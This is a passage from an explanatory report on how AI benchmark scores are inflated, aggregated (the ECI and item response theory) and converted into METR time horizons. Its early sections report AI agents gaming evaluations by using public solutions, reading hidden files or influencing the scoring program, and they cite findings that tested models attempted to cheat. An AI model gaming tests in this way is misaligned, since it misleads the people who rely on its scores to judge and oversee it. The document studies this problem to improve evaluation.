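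Llama 4 also showed how much such an advantage can change a model's ranking. In April 2025, Meta announced a score that put its Maverick model second on LMArena. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had adapted for conversation, not the version people could download. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd. The first score was accurate for the experimental version, which really was better at winning votes, but it revealed little about the model people could use.

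A buyer should therefore ask whether the tested model is the one on sale, and how many other versions the developer tried.

### Agents that exploit the scorer

AI agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks, may also be able to get a high score by looking up a published solution, reading files the testers meant to hide, or influencing the program that marks their work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial behaviour out of its 2022 experiments because the models were not capable enough for it. By July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was reporting that "every model we have tested for this behaviour attempted to cheat", as quoted in Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*.

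Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score is evidence of a capability only if an agent needs that capability to succeed. They call this condition "protocol validity". It concerns the whole procedure, including the agent's tools and the files it can reach, whereas construct validity also depends on whether the tasks are the right ones.

Their audit looks for three things in the records of a run:

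1. The test made a shortcut available.
2. The agent used it.
3. The agent's score rose as a result.

All three have to be present. If an agent opens a hidden file but doesn't use what it finds, the score can still be valid. An agent can also get a misleading score without breaking any rules. In one task, the agent had to design an efficient sorting procedure, and it received full marks for writing out the best known design, which was public. That is sensible behaviour for an engineer, but it isn't evidence that the agent can discover such designs.

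Shao and colleagues measure the inflation as the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. They audited 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. On one science benchmark, 67% of runs showed evidence that a shortcut existed and that the agent used it. Where they could compare scores with and without the shortcut, the inflation was between 0.45 and 1.00, apparently on a scale where full marks are 1. This comparison is possible only where the auditors have found a shortcut, so the figures don't measure inflation across agent benchmarks in general. The audit also relies on a language model to judge the evidence, although a second step checks the model's citations against the records.

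In a separate project, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to exploit weaknesses in eight benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored 100% on six of them without solving a single task. This proves that the weaknesses exist, but it doesn't prove that ordinary models' scores depend on them.

The effect on a headline number was very large for at least one model. *Notes from the Circus* reports that METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in three ways before OpenAI released the model in 2026.

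| Treatment of runs in which the model cheated | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four doublings. None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly, so the first may understate what the model can do. If models cheat mainly on tasks they find difficult, the second leaves an easier set of tasks. The third gives credit for work the model did not do. METR did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement.

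### Why rankings can survive when scores don't

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who published a book on benchmarks in 2026, argues that they have worked surprisingly well despite the many ways to inflate a score. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept test sets locked away. Instead, they put them online and competed on the same questions for years, and the field still made real progress.

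In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt explains that model rankings carry over to new data even though the scores don't. The best-known evidence comes from Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. After almost a decade of intense competition on two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they rebuilt both test sets with new pictures from the same sources, following the original instructions for selecting and labelling them.

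Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. When models were scored on whether the right label was among their top five guesses, the drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

The drop in scores was mostly due to a change in the test and was not a sign of false progress. If the models had been over-tuned to the old pictures, the newer models' scores should have fallen more, because researchers had designed those models after more years of trial and error on the same pictures. Instead, their scores fell less, and the order of the models stayed nearly the same. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and showed that they could recover almost exactly the original ImageNet scores by using only the easiest of the new ones.

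This strongly supports the order of the models, but it supports the sizes of the gaps between them much less. Three of the CIFAR-10 models illustrate this.

| Model | Original pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Basic ResNet | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% |
| PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| Gains | 2.4, then 2.5 | 4.5, then 5.8 |

The models rank in the same order on the old and new pictures, but the gains are larger on the new ones. Across all the models, a gain of one percentage point on the old test corresponded to 1.69 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 points for ImageNet. Measuring these ratios required building the new tests, so a reported 3-point gain on the old test didn't show how large the gain would be elsewhere.

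The defence extends a little beyond the order of the models. The old and new scores lay close to a straight line, and a straight-line conversion keeps the ratio between two gains the same, as the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit does. But the line can hold only over the range the models covered. For CIFAR-10, it predicts a score below zero on the new pictures for any model that scored under 43% on the old ones, yet a model that guessed at random among the ten categories would get about 10% on both.

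A more extreme experiment supports the same conclusion about how models rank. *ImageNot* (2024) describes a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet as much as possible except in size. Hardt reports that when researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

### When models prepare to different degrees

The models in those experiments had trained on the same pictures, but language models have trained on different data, and outsiders usually don't know what it contained. Hardt accepts that this threatens the rankings too, because a worse model may score higher if it was trained more for the test.

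Suppose that, without preparation, model A would score 70% and model B 65%. If training on similar questions adds 3 points to A's score and 12 to B's, they score 73% and 77%, and B wrongly ranks above A. A new set of questions of the same type may not reveal this, since B has practised that type and will probably do well on those too.

Hardt proposes giving every model the same practice before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems call this "train-before-test". Benchmarks of similar skills often give contradictory rankings of language models, but the rankings agree much better after equal practice. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found a similar improvement for two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, with a method that doesn't need a separate set of training examples.

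This suggests that unequal preparation caused much of the disagreement. It also means that Hardt's defence of rankings doesn't automatically apply to the scores developers publish today, which come from unequally prepared models. Outsiders can't easily correct those scores, because that requires training the models further, and many companies don't provide the access to do so.

Giving every model the same practice also changes what the test measures. The adjusted score shows how good a model can become at the task, which is useful for comparing the underlying models. But a firm that will use a model as sold needs to know how well it performs without extra training, and the unadjusted score shows that if the firm's work resembles the test. Even if the adjusted rankings agreed perfectly, we would learn only which model is better, not by how much.

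### What each remedy detects and costs

Testers have four common ways to find or prevent inflated scores. Each works against some kinds of preparation and not others.

| Remedy | What it works against | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Memorised questions and answers | Practice on similar questions | Outsiders can't check the questions |
| Fresh questions | Memorised questions and tuning to the old set | Practice on similar questions | Experts must write and mark them |
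| Perturbed copies, with changed names, numbers or wording | Memory of exact answers | A memorised method of solution | Low, but the changes may alter the difficulty |
| Rotating benchmark, with regular replacement of questions | Leaks that build up over time | Practice on the format | Constant writing, and retests of old models |

Private test sets follow Garrabrant's suggestion of keeping the measure secret from anyone who might game it. But they become less reliable with use. *BAITBENCH* points out that repeated attempts on the same hidden questions can pass information to developers, even if they never see a question. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. OpenAI could find the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because it had the problems and the tests, whereas users of a fully private benchmark have to trust its owner. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang,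 2026) suggests keeping the questions secret while publishing the procedures for writing and checking them, under independent supervision.

New questions give the most direct estimate of score inflation, but only if they are as hard as the old ones. Even a careful attempt to reproduce ImageNet lowered scores by 11 to 14 points, with no sign of over-tuning. Comparing the drops of different models helps show whether the new questions are harder. They probably are if all the models' scores fall by about the same amount. If one model falls 12 points and the others fall 2, that model probably had an advantage on the old set.

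Fresh questions become more expensive as models improve. Esposito and Zhang reason that a question distinguishes between the best models only when its difficulty is close to their level, and that few people can write such questions. They assume in their formal model that costs rise at an increasing rate, and their evidence on experts' pay comes from a company that sells such work, so the rate of increase is uncertain. But First Proof, a set of ten research problems that 11 mathematicians took from their own unpublished work, clearly shows the general problem. *BYOB* notes that in some of the fields involved, only dozens or hundreds of people worldwide have the expertise needed. Ten questions are also too few to measure a modest gain.

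Perturbed copies take much less work to make, since a program can change the numbers in a thousand word problems in seconds. A large drop in score is good evidence of memorisation if the changed problems are no harder than the originals. A small drop is less informative, because a model that had trained on thousands of similar problems would also do well with new numbers.

Rotating benchmarks such as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench replace their tasks over time, which limits how long any question can circulate before a model faces it. However, testers have to run older models on each new set to measure progress. Some researchers have proposed benchmarks that keep adding questions current models get wrong. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

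None of the four stops a developer from publishing only the best of many attempts, or an agent from exploiting the scorer. Checking for selective publication requires a record of every version tested, or a new test of the best one. Checking for exploitation requires someone to read the logs and, where possible, rerun the task with the shortcut removed.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail. It would include audit results, any requirements that the tests assume but the tasks don't state, checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner set of questions. For SWE-Bench Pro, that second score would give the actual gain on sound tasks, replacing the rough calculation above.

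## Joining many benchmarks into one scale

Even a benchmark with sound questions and reliable scores covers only a few years of progress before it saturates. FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, is too hard to distinguish the first GPT model from GPT-2. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are too capable to be distinguished by WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. Neither test can measure the progress from GPT-2 to o3.

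Analysts can still compare models that are far apart by using models in between. Suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new model took only a hard test, and a third model took both. We can add the third model's lead over the old one on the easy test to the new model's lead over the third on the hard test, but only if both tests measure leads in the same unit.

### From chess ratings to test questions

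Chess players solved a similar problem with a rating system designed by the physicist Arpad Elo. Each player has a rating S, and the chance that player A beats player B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A) ÷ 400))

A lead of 200 points gives a 76% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. After each game the winner gains points and the loser drops some, and the change is larger when the result is a surprise. Two players who have never met can compare ratings because they have opponents in common.

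Chess puzzles can have Elo ratings too, if we count a correct solution as a win for the player and a failure as a win for the puzzle. Puzzles that strong players fail to solve end up with high ratings.

If we replace the chess puzzle with an exam question, we get the simplest form of item response theory. A person with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − θ))

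This is Elo's equation in different units. One unit of ability equals about 174 Elo points, and a lead of that size gives a 73% chance of success in both systems.

The simplest form assumes that all questions separate strong test-takers from weak ones equally sharply. Real questions don't, so many versions add a number for each question's discrimination, a:

P(correct) = σ(a × (θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

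Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. When a is large, the chance of success rises from near zero to near one over a narrow range of ability.

A benchmark's precision and range depend on how much its questions vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of a benchmark with 1,000 questions. If the questions are about equally difficult, small differences in capability change the score a lot, but only near that difficulty. If their difficulty varies widely, the benchmark covers a much wider range of capability, but its results are noisier because it has fewer questions at each level.

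Adding discrimination makes the equation fit real answers better, but one unit of ability then changes the odds of success by different amounts on different questions. In the simplest form of the equation, one extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on every question. With discrimination included, the multiplier is still about 2.7 on a question whose discrimination, a, is 1, but rises to about 7.4 when a is 2.

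### The equation behind the ECI

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind apply this equation to whole benchmarks:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

- score(m, b) is the share of benchmark b that model m gets right.
- C_m is the model's capability.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, or discrimination.
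- σ is the link function, which turns the gap between capability and difficulty into a score.

Only the scores are known at the start. A computer program looks for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores at once, with a small penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models do little to connect the tests. Epoch AI describes a later version of the index that uses 41 benchmarks.

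The scores can't determine a zero point or a unit. The predicted scores stay the same if 5 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and every slope is halved. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The published index rescales these values to 130 and 150, so one original unit equals about 24 points, and gaps that were equal on the original scale remain equal.

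The slopes matter more because they affect how far apart the scale places two models. Suppose two models score 27% and 88% on the same benchmark. On the logistic curve, 27% corresponds to −1 and 88% to 2, so the slope multiplied by the gap in capability must equal 3. The models are therefore 3 units apart if the slope is 1, but only 1.5 units apart if it is 2.

The program has to use other benchmarks to work out which slope is right, because these two scores are not enough. If the same two models appear to be 1.5 units apart on other benchmarks, a slope of 2 fits best. Each slope therefore depends on the others, and if the slopes are wrong for the benchmarks in one part of the scale, the program will overstate or understate all progress in that part.

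The link function also affects the spacing. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The two fitted about equally well, with the curve accounting for 86.4% of the variation in scores and the line for 86.8%. But going from 80% to 90% is the same improvement as going from 50% to 60% with the line, and twice as large with the curve.

This makes less difference in practice than the example suggests, because a model near the top of one benchmark is usually near the middle of another. Lewis doubts that the ECI has equal steps, but accepts that a different curve would mostly change small gaps and leave the broad shape of the trend unchanged.

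Ho and colleagues also tested how much their results depended on the choice of benchmarks by dropping some at random, 100 times. In 95% of the trials, the best models' estimated progress was between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, close to the original 0.55. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units, or about 3 ECI points, higher on benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported than on those they hadn't, but a random split could easily have produced that gap. This slightly eases the worry that training for benchmarks inflated the scores, though reporting a benchmark is only a rough sign that a developer trained for it.

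Some weaknesses remain. The equation treats each benchmark as a single item, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding information. Most models score near zero on the newest benchmarks, so the program probably overestimates how hard those are. Many scores also come from outside sources that used different scaffolds.

### How much one number can capture

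A single capability number makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found this pattern in people's test results and proposed that a general factor, now called *g*, explained it.

AI benchmarks show a similar pattern. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

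Researchers can also estimate how much of the variation in scores a single factor could explain. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* estimates about half for the data behind the ECI.

The number of factors found in benchmark scores depends on the choice of tests, models and statistical method. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one research team found three factors in language models' scores (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another found only one. Kearns found one dominant factor in raw scores but three after converting the same scores to log-odds.

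Correlations between benchmarks also depend on the range of models compared. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, which raises the correlations, much as reading scores correlate with height among schoolchildren of different ages.

The remaining variation partly reflects what different developers work on. In Epoch AI's analysis, the second-largest component was high for models good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called this component "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's Claude models. The component was only borderline significant, but it matches Anthropic's known focus on programming agents.

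*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes a different second component in data on 19 models and five benchmarks. This component separated school mathematics and short programming problems from harder mathematics and graduate-level science. With so few models and tests, the split may not appear in other data.

Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on all kinds of tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

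Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI sees stronger evidence in the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data. In a deep world, a higher ECI is a good reason to expect improvement on tasks that no benchmark covers, whereas in a contingent world it mostly shows improvement on the kinds of task that developers chose to work on.

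### Whether progress sped up in 2024

The ECI's best-known result is an apparent acceleration in 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the capabilities of the best models over time. The bend fell in April 2024, and the line was 1.95 times as steep afterward. In tests on artificial data, the method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also gave a false positive in 38% of cases where the pace had not changed.

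Epoch AI later repeated the analysis with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The top ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The second rate is 1.85 times the first (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.1), which Epoch AI describes as a 90% acceleration. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

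The bent line fitted better than a straight one in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the criterion. But only 17 models set a new record during those four years, so the result depends on few data points. Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with a smooth exponential curve, which would represent a gradual speed-up over the whole period.

Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and the training methods behind them. The dates don't quite match, since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 and the 90% interval for the bend ends in August. But the method may have put the bend too early. Epoch AI's more recent analysis fits separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, and the reasoning line starts almost 5 points higher. The two lines meet in about February 2024 if the reasoning line is extended backwards. So if scores jumped suddenly in September,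 fitting a continuous line could put the bend several months too early.

Reasoning models may not be the whole explanation, however. These scores from Epoch AI are all for models without reasoning.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.2 |

Scores rose about 4 points a year from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus, and almost 11 points in the following year. The scores have wide confidence intervals, and a different choice of models would change the rates. Still, it seems that either ordinary models also began to improve faster in 2024, or something about the scale made it look that way.

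### Lewis's alternative explanation

Lewis suspects a problem with the scale. Developers and researchers released many new benchmarks from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, programming and other tasks that take several steps of reasoning. Lewis calculates that their slopes in the ECI are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks, or about twice as steep without the penalty on extreme values.

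The equation allows for steeper slopes, so they create a false acceleration only if the program underestimates them. Suppose the new benchmarks are twice as steep as the old ones, but the program estimates that they are only 1.5 times as steep. It would then overstate gains on the new benchmarks by a third, and steady progress of 8.3 points a year would appear to speed up to about 11, well short of 15.5. This calculation is rough, because the penalty also affects the capability estimates, but it suggests that underestimated slopes alone would not produce the full effect.

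Lewis also argues that the new benchmarks changed what the index measures. Suppose models gain 5 points a year in factual knowledge and 15 in reasoning. If reasoning makes up 30% of the index, the index rises by 8 points a year. If new benchmarks increase that share to 90%, the index rises by 14 points a year, even though models are improving at the same rates as before.

Time horizons may have the same problem. METR's tasks included one group of very short software tasks and another of much longer ones, and Lewis argues that the longer tasks separate models more sharply. The best models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones at around the time their progress appeared to speed up. If Lewis is right, the ECI and the time horizons agree because they share a flaw, so their agreement is not independent evidence of an acceleration.

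### Epoch AI's cross-checks

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration in four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date, and judged them mainly by how well they predicted the following six months.

| Measure | Evidence of acceleration? |
|---|---|
| ECI | Yes |
| Logarithm of METR's time horizon | Yes |
| Index of several mathematics benchmarks | Yes |
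| Index based on WeirdML V2 | No |

On the three measures where progress sped up, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best, with reasoning models improving about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the data don't show exactly how progress sped up.

WeirdML V2 tests whether models can write working code with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI found no speedup in progress on this benchmark and suggests the reason is that recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

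Lewis's explanation also fits the results. The index based on WeirdML V2 uses a single benchmark, so it doesn't join older tests to newer ones as the mathematics index does. Only one of the mathematics index's main benchmarks predates 2024, and Lewis finds that this benchmark's slope is 30% to 40% lower than those of the newer ones.

Epoch AI accepts that the three accelerating measures focus on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers and developers have made a special effort, so it doesn't claim to have found an acceleration across all kinds of task. The two sides mainly disagree about whether progress sped up even in mathematics and programming.

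Reasoning models seem to have brought at least a one-off improvement. On Epoch AI's figures, o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024. GPT-4.5, a much-anticipated model without reasoning, scored 137.6 ten weeks later, and the 90% intervals for the two scores don't overlap. New benchmarks appearing over time can't explain a gap between models released so close together, although an index weighted towards reasoning could exaggerate it. But this jump doesn't show that progress was faster afterwards.

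### How to find out

The most helpful check on whether progress sped up in 2024 would be to give the same test to every leading model since 2022 that is still available. Researchers could write a large set of mathematics questions for it, ranging from easy to extremely hard. If progress still appeared to speed up in 2024, changes in the mix of benchmarks could not be the reason. The result would still depend on the link function used to space the scores, so researchers should check whether the acceleration appears under several reasonable choices. Repeating the exercise with translation or editing would show whether any acceleration extended beyond the subjects that developers had targeted.

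Developers who trailed the leaders provide another test. If the scale is stretched above an ECI of about 127, each developer's progress should appear to speed up when its models pass that level, whether in 2024 or 2025. If a new training method caused the acceleration, each developer should speed up when it adopts the method, whatever its models' scores at the time. The faster gains among models without reasoning fit the stretched scale, but they would also fit improvements in ordinary training during 2024.

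More detailed data would also make the slopes more reliable. Ho and colleagues recommend using results on individual questions instead of one total score per benchmark, but for many benchmarks nobody has published such results.

### What the index can be used for

The ECI is good for ranking models, including models that have never been tested on the same benchmark, as long as the gap between their scores is large compared with the uncertainty. On Epoch AI's figures, Claude Fable 5 (162.5) is clearly ahead of GPT-5 (150) but not of GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7), because each score could be off by about 3 points.

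The equation can also predict a model's score on a benchmark it hasn't taken, using the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues found that the equation accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The predictions are worse for specialised models. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the equation predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse.

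The ECI is also good for measuring how many months one developer is behind another. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, a level that GPT-5.4 Pro had passed a little over four months earlier. Allowing for the uncertainty in Kimi K3's score, the lag was between about three and seven months. Measuring a lag this way doesn't require every ECI point to represent the same increase in capability.

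The ECI is much less reliable for comparing gains at different points on the scale. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability rose by about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by about 1 unit from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although many people found the second step less impressive. They suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual, or that sparse data on early models made the first estimate inaccurate. The spacing of the scale could also be wrong, and the index alone isn't enough to rule that out.

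A specialised model that is excellent in its own field may also get a low score on the index. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a model with a general score of 155 might score 160 in mathematics.

Scores from different versions of the index shouldn't be mixed. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. Llama 3-70B scored 119.1 in Epoch AI's analysis of models up to December 2025 and 122.6 in the version from September 2026. The 3.5-point difference equals about three months of progress at the recent rate.

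## Converting capability into human working time

An ECI score of 155 means little to someone who hasn't seen other models' scores. METR's time horizons use a familiar unit, the hours skilled people need for a task. The calculation ignores how long the AI takes, so a horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the AI system can work for two hours.

How much a longer horizon shows about capability depends on how closely a task's difficulty for AI tracks the time people take to do it, and on which people METR times.

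### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It has five steps:

1. Choose tasks of very different lengths. The original set had 170, mostly from software work. People needed 30 seconds or less for 66 of them, between a minute and about 30 hours for 97, and about eight hours for each of the other seven. A program marks every answer.
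2. Time skilled people on the tasks. They know the field but not the particular project. METR averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean, by which times of 1 hour and 4 hours average to 2 hours. If too few people succeed, it uses an expert's estimate.
3. Run each AI system several times on each task and record every run as a success or a failure. Where a task gives partial marks, METR sets a pass mark.
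4. Fit a curve that gives the system's chance of success at each length of task. The curve uses the logarithm of human time, so going from 10 to 20 minutes counts as the same increase as going from 10 to 20 hours.
5. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

These examples show the range of the original tasks.

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
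| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a tool for testing financial trades run about 30 times faster |

Kwa and colleagues think a task has to take about an hour before it could be a worthwhile project by itself. Shorter tasks are more like steps in a project.

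### A worked example

If h is a system's 50% horizon and t is the time a task takes people, the curve is

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

where β is the slope and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI. The two equations have the same form, with log₂ h in place of capability and log₂ t in place of difficulty. But the ECI has to estimate difficulty from the AI systems' own scores, whereas METR gets it by timing people, which is why its results come out in minutes and hours.

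Suppose a system has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than 60 minutes, so the number inside the brackets is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and σ(1.2) is 77%. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

To find the 80% horizon, we convert an 80% chance of success to odds of 4 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by the slope gives 2.3, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon of an hour, or about 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues likewise found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

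On the same curve, the 95% horizon is about 2 minutes and the 99% horizon about 18 seconds. Neither figure is very reliable, because both depend heavily on the curve having the right shape at its far end.

Even the 80% horizon is less informative than it looks. METR (2026) explains in a note on the measure's limitations that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the top and the bottom separately. Suppose the system in the example gets better only at long tasks. The best-fitting curve might then have a 50% horizon of 80 minutes and a slope of 0.4. The 80% horizon would fall from 12 minutes to about 7, although the system hasn't become worse at anything. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten.

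### The record so far

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2025. The best had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The table gives its results for five models, followed by METR's later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

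| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 13 |

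In spring 2026, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, describes how the estimate excited people on social media despite METR's warning about figures that high.

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months with its newer tasks. At that rate, a horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold when the doubling time is seven months.

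The doubling time depends on which models and tasks are used to calculate it, as METR's earlier results show, so these two figures alone are not enough to conclude that progress has become twice as fast.

| Models | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using the original estimates for the oldest models |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

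When METR changed its tasks, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell by a fifth, even though most of the models were the same. The estimated time horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones.

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is much shorter than 196 days but longer than 89, so it could support a claim of either acceleration or slowdown, depending on which earlier number we compare it with. A fair comparison would need the same tasks and the same way of choosing models in both periods.

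Projections are even less certain. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues calculated that if the trend continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from 16 hours to 167 in about a year. Moss fitted four curves to METR's data and found that they matched past horizons about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A close fit to past horizons is therefore little reason to trust any one projection.

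### Why the estimates blur for the best models

When a system can do most of the longest tasks, as Opus 4.6 could, METR has little evidence about the task length at which the system's success rate would drop to 50%.

Suppose METR has ten tasks that take people 16 hours each. With a slope of 0.6, a system with a 12-hour horizon should complete about 44% of them, and a system with a 24-hour horizon about 59%. The estimated horizon can therefore double when a system completes about six tasks instead of four, a difference that could easily be luck.

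Running the system more times doesn't help much, because it tends to either succeed every time or fail every time on the same task. Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen calculated that if a system's runs on a task were independent, they would all agree in about 60% of cases. In METR's data, they agreed in 83%. METR therefore needs more long tasks, which are expensive to time. In Time Horizon 1.1, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

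Choices in the analysis also affect long time horizons more than short ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake METR corrected in how its program discouraged extreme values. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. This is probably why METR later lowered its January 2026 figure for Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 293.

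The interval for Opus 4.6 covers 3.7 doublings, which is more than a year of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. David Rein of METR wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The model's estimated horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, which had come out two months before, and Lee thinks this jump contributed a lot to the impression that AI was accelerating. But with an interval this wide, the jump could be mostly noise.

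In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responds that the tasks ran out only because METR asks for 50% success. If METR required 80% or 95%, Mythos Preview would still have plenty of room to improve on the same tasks. Marcus also thinks 50% is a low bar, since generative AI's main problem has been unreliability.

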